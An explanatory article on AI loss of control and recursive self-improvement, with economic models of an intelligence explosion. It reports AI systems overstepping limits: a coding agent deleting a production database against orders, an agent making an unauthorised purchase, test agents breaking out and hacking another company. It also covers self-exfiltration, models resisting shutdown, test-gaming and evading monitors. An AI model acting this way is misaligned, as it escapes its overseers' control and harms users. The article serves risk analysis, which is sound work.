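# Loss of control and recursive self-improvement as AI risks, and whether they get less attention than misuse

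## What loss of control, self-improvement and misuse mean

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better still. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or with a biological weapon. All three concerns centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models.

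Worry about machines escaping human control is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good all raised it. Governments took it up much later. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, they named both misuse and problems of control as risks of the most advanced AI. Some claim that misuse has since received most of the practical work, and that loss of control and self-improvement have received too little. Whether that is true depends partly on how these terms are defined, and official definitions differ.

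### Two official definitions

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; mass manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible origins it gives include deception, self-replication, self-improvement and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

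The other definition comes from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. In the glossary of the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In the main text, they write instead that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The two descriptions are not quite the same, because a country might know exactly how to regain control, by switching off and replacing its data centres, but find the cost ruinous.

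The larger difference is between the EU's wording and the Report's. Under the EU's wording, control is lost once people cannot reliably steer the model, while the Report's also requires that they have no good way to regain control. In one real case, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to make no changes. This fits the EU's wording because the user had plainly failed to direct the agent, but it doesn't fit the Report's because the agent was easy to stop.

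Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, think the EU's drafters never meant to include such cases. Every risk on the EU's list must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale, and the loss of one database meets neither condition. Their narrow reading seems legally better, but the broader, literal one is still possible, and the choice affects any measure of how much attention loss of control gets. Under the broad reading, a model that cheats to get a high score on a test is a case of loss of control, and much everyday work on reliability counts as work on the problem. There may be no real cases to study under the narrow reading.

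Stix and colleagues also looked for a definition of "loss of control" in older industries but found none they could borrow. In aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, in the car industry a skid, and in the nuclear industry anything from a runaway chain reaction to a missing radioactive source.

### Degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) centers on a scale with three degrees of loss of control. Stix and colleagues read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic cost of the outcome. They placed those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic cost as a proxy for both.

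The mildest degree, Deviation, covers small harms that people can easily stop. Examples include the deleted database and a purchase by Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Operator bought an item when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit for Deviation at about $1.4 billion by adjusting a figure from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment for inflation. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more.

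Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty. In a published scenario called CyberChain Reaction, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, which drastically slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios describe Bounded loss of control. The other four describe human extinction, the standard example of Strict loss of control, which is total and permanent.

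Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the Bounded and Strict degrees because none of the 12 scenarios falls below the $1.4 billion line. The least costly would cost about $30 billion. This is decent evidence of how writers use the phrase, but weaker evidence of where the danger begins, since people who write disaster scenarios seldom write about small disasters. The plot also uses one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so it cannot distinguish a brief, terrible harm from one that is mild but endless. Extinction is unusually easy to price, which, as the researchers acknowledge, may have inflated its share of the scenarios.

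Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish a decisive loss of control, which is an open and quick takeover, from an accumulative one, in which weaknesses build up until some event triggers a loss of control. They also distinguish active loss, where an AI system works against its overseers, from passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Active loss can be gradual too, since an AI system could undermine its overseers over several years. Bengio and colleagues confine their discussion of loss of control to the active kind and treat part of the passive kind under human autonomy, so even a count of the pages their Report gives to loss of control would depend on which kind was counted.

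A speaker interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* considers gradual loss of control the most dangerous kind, because people may not notice it until too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine how this could happen through internal deployment, an AI company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. They consider control lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to code, infrastructure or tests in time to prevent serious harm. Public descriptions of company safeguards include a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which a fast agent can change a lot of code. Reviewers who have learned to trust the agent may also read its code less carefully each month, so nobody could identify the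 day on which control ended.

### What would have to go wrong

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an active loss of control. An AI system must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to use its abilities that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or a power grid.

The usual explanation for the harmful tendency is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. Sometimes developers reward a goal that is a poor proxy for the one they want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In other cases developers reward the right goal, but the system learns a different one from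 its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its behaviour during training could not have shown whether it had learned to seek the coin or the spot, because both aims led it to the same place.

Malfunctions as well as misalignment could trigger a loss of control, according to Stix and colleagues, and malfunctions could still occur if someone solved the alignment problem completely. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Assessments of those abilities have changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long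 periods. By September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) described systems that complete AI research tasks which take human experts hours to days.

### Self-improvement, from Good's argument to the present

Those research tasks have made recursive self-improvement a practical concern, but the idea is much older. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the central passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall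 far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good opened his abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not warning against the project. In his account, keeping control depends entirely on the proviso that the machine is docile, and his argument gives no reason to expect that it will be.

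Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the word "unquestionably" is also too strong. A machine that can design a better machine guarantees another step, but the steps may shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, yet the total gain stays below 20 points. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or research may have to wait for computing power, data or people. Whether the steps shrink or grow has to be measured, because Good's reasoning cannot settle it.

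The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it in the 2000s, and they complain that people have used it inconsistently since. Some apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, which would include most tools in history. Others apply it only when the process is fully automated. Scribner (2026), writing for the news site Axios in *What "RSI" means*, uses the stricter definition, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

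Several recent papers use "self-improvement" more loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes improvement through a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. No single program has to rewrite itself, but the gains from one round must add to the capacity for the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also allows many people to remain in the loop, as long as the organisation checks and adopts the AI's contributions efficiently.

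The process has begun in this looser sense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites AI companies' own reports that AI is speeding up their research. Chan and colleagues note that the share of Anthropic's research and development work done by AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. People were still closely involved in the rest. A rising share does not by itself show that each round strengthens the next, much less that an explosion is under way. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for a mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether an explosion is possible while expecting much the same future.

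### How self-improvement bears on control

Loss of control does not require self-improvement. The system in CyberChain Reaction needs access to critical infrastructure and the ability to resist removal, and it could have both without designing a successor. Passive loss of control requires even less, since people can hand over decisions to systems that never change. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke out and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their task was to complete the test, not to build better AI.

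Self-improvement does not guarantee a loss of control. AI could speed up research while people can still inspect and reject each new model. Chan and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that it could speed up the research that makes models safer. Scribner likewise argues that the threshold itself is dangerous only if human control is missing.

The two risks are linked because self-improvement can weaken the defences against loss of control. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system that helps to build its successor could pass on its aims. Faster progress also leaves less time to discover these problems, and much of it would happen in internal deployment, before outsiders had seen the model. None of this is inevitable, but together these concerns explain why many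 researchers now treat self-improvement as the most worrying route to a loss of control.

### Misuse, and where the line blurs

Misuse is when a person sets out to cause harm and a model helps by following their instructions, for example by helping them attack a hospital's computers. In the EU's list, the entries on weapons and cyberattacks both refer to lowering the barriers for "malicious actors", while the entry on loss of control doesn't mention any such person.

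Misuse and loss of control call for different defences. Against misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for suspicious ones and close the accounts of people who make them. The model isn't working against the developer. In an active loss of control, the model may itself evade the monitoring, and training it to refuse harmful requests helps little if it resists being shut down. Testing differs as well. A test for misuse mainly has to show how much a model could help an attacker. For loss of control, testers also need to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

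Carlucci and colleagues add that analysts of cyber misuse have a standard breakdown of an attack into steps and decades of records from which to estimate the chance of each step. Analysts of loss of control have no agreed breakdown and no past catastrophes to count.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap when a model's weights are stolen. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The EU's drafters use a single term, "(self-)exfiltration", for the removal of weights from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". It is misuse if a thief copies the weights to plan an attack, and loss of control if the model copies itself to a server its developer cannot reach. But a thief could also take the weights and tell the model to keep itself running and resist every attempt to stop it. Bengio and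 colleagues recognise that someone may direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it. This case begins as misuse, with the model obeying the thief, and ends with a system nobody can shut down. Better security for the weights would help in all three cases, so a comparison of the two risks cannot count it under only one.

### The claim of neglect in four questions

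Claims about "attention" are too vague to check because the word can refer to budgets, headlines, tests, papers or laws, and a risk can rank high in one and low in another. Four narrower questions have answers that people can look up or count.

1. What do developers and researchers test? Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that produce a score for a model. If the claim holds, fewer of them should measure the abilities and tendencies behind loss of control than the abilities behind biological or cyber misuse.
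2. What do companies' own rules require? Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. These documents set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. The thing to compare is how precise the threshold for self-improvement is, and how much it obliges the company to do, beside the threshold for biological weapons.
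3. What do researchers study? Papers can be sorted by subject and counted, with the caution that a broad definition of loss of control will find many more of them than a narrow one.
4. What does the law demand? A law can name a risk without requiring anything specific about it. Carlucci and colleagues find that neither the EU's code nor California's law on frontier AI defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

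Whether loss of control seems to get less attention than misuse may depend on where one looks. The EU's list of risks includes loss of control alongside nuclear and biological weapons, so someone who looked only at that list might see no neglect. Less attention is also not necessarily too little. A smaller share might be reasonable if loss of control is much less likely than misuse, or if nobody yet knows what work would reduce it. But if loss of control is harder to reverse, even an equal share might be too little.

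## A model of AI research that speeds itself up

Good's argument left open whether the steps of self-improvement grow or shrink. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues addressed that question with a short mathematical model. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior staff from OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jack Clark) and Microsoft (Eric Horvitz).

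Their model covers only software (algorithms, data and training methods) and holds the stock of computer chips fixed. A company can use a better AI system in its own research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had already argued that feedback from automated research could outweigh diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two papers are not independent.

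### A workforce that enlarges itself

AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further. Better chips have long helped engineers design the next chips, but the engineers still did most of the designing. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the work, and at full automation it speeds up all of it.

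An automated workforce could then grow very fast. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running an AI system at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, largely because of better software and partly because of cheaper hardware. They conclude that today's efficiency gains alone would make it 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

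Chan and colleagues estimate that the automated research workforce would start at the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an error of about ten times in either direction (2 million to 200 million). Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate starts from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5·10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million.

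The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research and none for customers. Even with a tenth of that capacity, a company would have some 2 million AI researchers by the central estimate, so these assumptions matter less than what so many researchers could usefully do. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their present staff. That is likely true, but it doesn't follow that ten times the staff would speed it up as much. A restaurant with ten cooks and two ovens would suffer if nine cooks left, but ninety more would help little because they would have to share the ovens.

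### When the loop speeds up

The model adapts an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality. If this year's methods get the same result as last year's with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. E is the effective amount of research labour, t is time, and dA/dt is how fast A rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower λ means they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0, a workforce of fixed size would improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage by which the same workforce can improve it each year.

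Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. If a new method lets the company run each AI researcher on half the computing power, the same machines can run twice as many. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). Doubling software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress 2^β times harder. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty, and the growth rate rises as A rises. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, it falls.

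The step from A to E holds exactly only if A measures how efficiently a company can run its AI. If A instead measures how efficiently it can train a system of a given ability, then a higher A makes the researchers cleverer rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that cleverness adds to the workforce in the same proportion, but admit this is questionable.

### Two worked cases

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI. It covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

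With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the first, Chan and colleagues use the present pace, at which software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes 8.5 doublings. They round up to nine, which take

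4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The same study includes a case with r below 1. Ho and Whitfill point out that research takes experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need computing power, or compute. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. After adjusting such figures, Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two thirds of the cost of research. In a standard economic formula, that share means that doubling the researchers without adding compute raises research effort by only about 26%. This cuts the exponent on labour to a third, from 1.40 to 0.47, and r falls to 0.46. Each doubling then takes about 46% longer than the last.

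| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39: months it takes | Total months | r = 0.46: months it takes | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 54.9 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 16.0 | 43.1 | 127.5 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17.2 | 91.5 | 282 |

The same nine doublings take 17 months in one case and more than 23 years in the other, and the cases differ only in how much weight compute has in research.

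Both cases start from today's pace, so they leave out the initial boost from the arrival of the AI workforce. Suppose a company goes overnight from a few thousand researchers to a few million. With the labour exponent at 0.47, a thousandfold increase makes progress about 25 times as fast. Progress then slows because r is below 1, but software quality doubles more than eight times in the roughly nine months before progress returns to today's pace. At today's pace, those doublings would take over three years. A large burst of progress is therefore possible even when r is too low for the acceleration to sustain itself.

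With λ at 1.40, the same thousandfold increase would make software quality double in about twelve minutes. Ho and Whitfill explain that the equation gives this absurd result because economists built it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, although some discoveries have to come one after another and experiments take time. In reality, automation would also arrive in stages, which would spread the burst over a longer period.

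### How well anyone knows r

The central estimates of r in the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill got these numbers by comparing the growth of software quality in each field with the growth in published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, not yearly data, so they had to assume steady progress. For language models, they tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth after 2022. Dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of a weighted mix of staff and compute gives an r of about 0.96, before any correction for fixed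 compute. The choice of method is enough to move r across the threshold.

The separate estimates of λ and β are even less reliable. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. But the 17-month figure depends on both the ratio of λ to β and the difference between them. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

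The estimates of r may be too high. They come from years in which companies were also adding compute very quickly, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from the extra compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Improvements like it might be worth less if the stock of chips were fixed.

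Other errors push the other way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and improvements in the tools that surround it. They also count all researchers equally, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Counting papers could bias r in either direction. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique borrowed from computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the work behind them, while counting all vision papers would include much work that had no effect on language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a fuller count would raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research inside companies.

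### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. The ratio r measures only diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, which seems fair given the paper counts alone but too generous when the OpenAI figures are included.

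A test published in July 2026 by the evaluation organisation METR also gives direct evidence of how quickly today's AI runs out of ideas. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* warns against reading too much into such tests, because current agents cannot do the whole research job. Their returns would flatten even if a later system that does the whole job could set off an explosion.

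#### Compute

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how easily more thinking can replace more experiments. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far companies shift from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. AI researchers could then make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments, and an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because human researchers alone could have caused an explosion under that condition.

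They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and they analysed them in two ways. The first assumes that researchers need raw compute. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking produces no progress without extra experiments.

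Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute.

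The answer depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works at large scale. Researchers already make some predictions this way, and AI might learn to make better ones. But AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* pointed out that some algorithms work at large scale but not at small. More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the newest models by the same proportion, and companies then train larger models. Researchers may also have concentrated on methods for large machines because they expected machines to keep getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, with compute fixed, AI might look for methods that get more out of small training runs.

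Even if thinking and experiments were strict complements, AI research would speed up somewhat before compute ran short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that the length of this early phase depends on how strongly the two complement each other. Epoch knew of no good estimate of that, and the available data can add little, as Whitfill and Wu's two answers show.

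#### Data

AI systems have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of it to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write examples for AI to copy, but they will struggle to write them for systems more capable than themselves.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around the shortage of data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. AI research may suit this method well, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology suits it less, because checking an idea may take weeks in a laboratory. A shortage of data might therefore limit what the resulting systems can do in other fields without stopping AI research from speeding itself up.

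Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but improves more slowly at most other work. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI improves one part of the training process until another part limits overall progress. Some parts have little room to improve. For example, if code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

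#### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose people must do one of every ten hours of research, and AI does the other nine instantly. Research then runs ten times as fast, and making the AI quicker or cheaper won't speed it up further. That would require AI to take over part of the remaining hour.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models gains in efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency gains let a company run more AI researchers on the same compute, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Since the tasks are complements, the outcome depends on how fast the human share shrinks. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it tests only the slowdown from tasks that still need people.

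Chan and colleagues cite a related economic model in which sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research together could, in principle, still produce an explosion. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be the last to be automated. Debugging is one candidate, since OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues mention another, taste, which is a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

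#### Long training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every improvement required training a new model from scratch, a company could complete only about four rounds of improvement a year, however many AI researchers it had. It could shorten the rounds by training an existing model further, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much time either would save.

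### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

The r model applies only from full automation onwards, which has not happened. Cunningham and colleagues offer a test that can be used before then. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress speeding up while the supply of people, compute and other outside inputs stays the same. This is weaker than an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but it is a necessary step towards one.

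They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that raising the score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year in the data they use, so they set the return to research, which is λ/β in their notation too, at 1. This means that making algorithms 15% more efficient takes 15% more research effort, so a new model that scores one point higher must raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

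Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that the company's AI model, Claude, made them four times as productive. They then spread this gain over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. The calculation is rough. The survey concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff are also only one input to research, so raising their productivity does not raise total research effort by the same amount. These problems suggest that 9% is too high for the period.

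But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add much more per point than the earliest did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 11% if r were 1.39, the value in Chan and colleagues' example. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but they do not rule out that it soon will be. Their calculation excludes a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which then buys more chips.

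### Why an explosion needs ever shorter generations

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and the total time never exceeds 19 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the equation makes software quality infinite within that time. Researchers in the field treat this as a sign that the model must fail before then, and Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1.

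AI improves in rounds, and the equation leaves out how long each round takes. The asymptote depends on this generation time, the time from one system to its successor (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). If a round can never take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so ability at the end of the year is finite too, however large the steps. Growth towards a vertical asymptote needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

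The length of each round must also shrink fast enough. Infinitely many rounds fit into two years if they last one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, but if they last one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. The size of each improvement hardly matters by comparison, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

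At the end of Chan and colleagues' 17 months, software quality is doubling about every two weeks. If each new system still took three months to train, a company could keep up that pace only by making each one's software quality about 100 times that of its predecessor. That is mathematically possible, but small, quick improvements would no longer be enough.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote even when improvement is continuous. The example is

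dA/dt = A log A.

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises forever, but slowly. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. A could grow this way if it were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number rose, because they shared ideas. Among continuous equations, this is a rare case between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. Ord argues that once rounds take time and cannot shrink to nothing, a strong feedback loop normally produces this kind of growth.

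Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β. Both quantities have a threshold of 1. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If both exponents were half as large, λ/β would still be about 1.39, while Ord's r would be about 1.20.

Ord expects the generation time to hit a floor. The growth rate would rise while AI replaced slower human work, level off once rounds could get no shorter, and fall as software approached its limits. Researchers could not tell from measurements along the way which kind of growth was under way. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not lead to an asymptote if the pattern continued, even though it looks explosive. This limits what Cunningham and colleagues' test can establish, since a loop that sustains itself today may stop doing so at the next bottleneck. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, which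 would at least show how near the floor is.

The result suggests that capability is unlikely to become infinite in finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an explosion. It is much weaker evidence against an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which requires only that years of progress happen within months. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would deliver a decade of progress every year.

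## How control could be lost: a laboratory of ten thousand AI researchers

Even if research speeds up, people stay in control as long as they can inspect and reject each new model. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives three reasons to doubt that they could keep doing so. AI researchers would write far more than people can check. Their progress would speed up further progress, leaving people little time to study each model. And automation would speed up capability research, which expands what AI systems can do, more than alignment research, which tries to ensure that they pursue the aims people intended.

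The laboratory is hypothetical, but companies are planning for something like it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects a fully automated research system by 2028. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Both work for companies that benefit from such expectations. But in interviews that Lermen cites, 20 of 25 leading AI researchers, some of them academics, named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

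### More text than anyone can read

Lermen imagines 10,000 AI agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second. In a day of 86,400 seconds they produce

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^11 tokens,

or roughly 10^12. Lermen compares this with 1,000 people who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. They get through

1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 = 6 × 10^8 words a week,

which is roughly 10^8 a day. Counting one word as one token, the agents write about 10,000 words for every word that people can read.

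The writing speed is the least reliable number here. It comes from a test of how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run one model. The agents in Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers wrote only about 17 tokens a second. The table applies both speeds to Lermen's laboratory and to one with only 100 agents, keeping the number of readers at a thousand.

| Agents | Tokens per second, each | Tokens a day, in total | Share that 1,000 people could read |
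|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 860 billion | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 17 | 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8.6 billion | 1% |
| 100 | 17 | 150 million | 57% |

At the higher speed, a single agent writes about as much as all thousand people can read. Even at the lower speed, a company that wanted to read everything would need 17 or 18 readers for each agent.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a much smaller laboratory that has already existed at Anthropic, where AI agents did alignment research on their own. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* puts the number of agents at nine, although Lermen cites the project as a case of thousands working in parallel. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. At 17 tokens a second, that would be 50 million tokens, which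 would take one person about 83 weeks to read.

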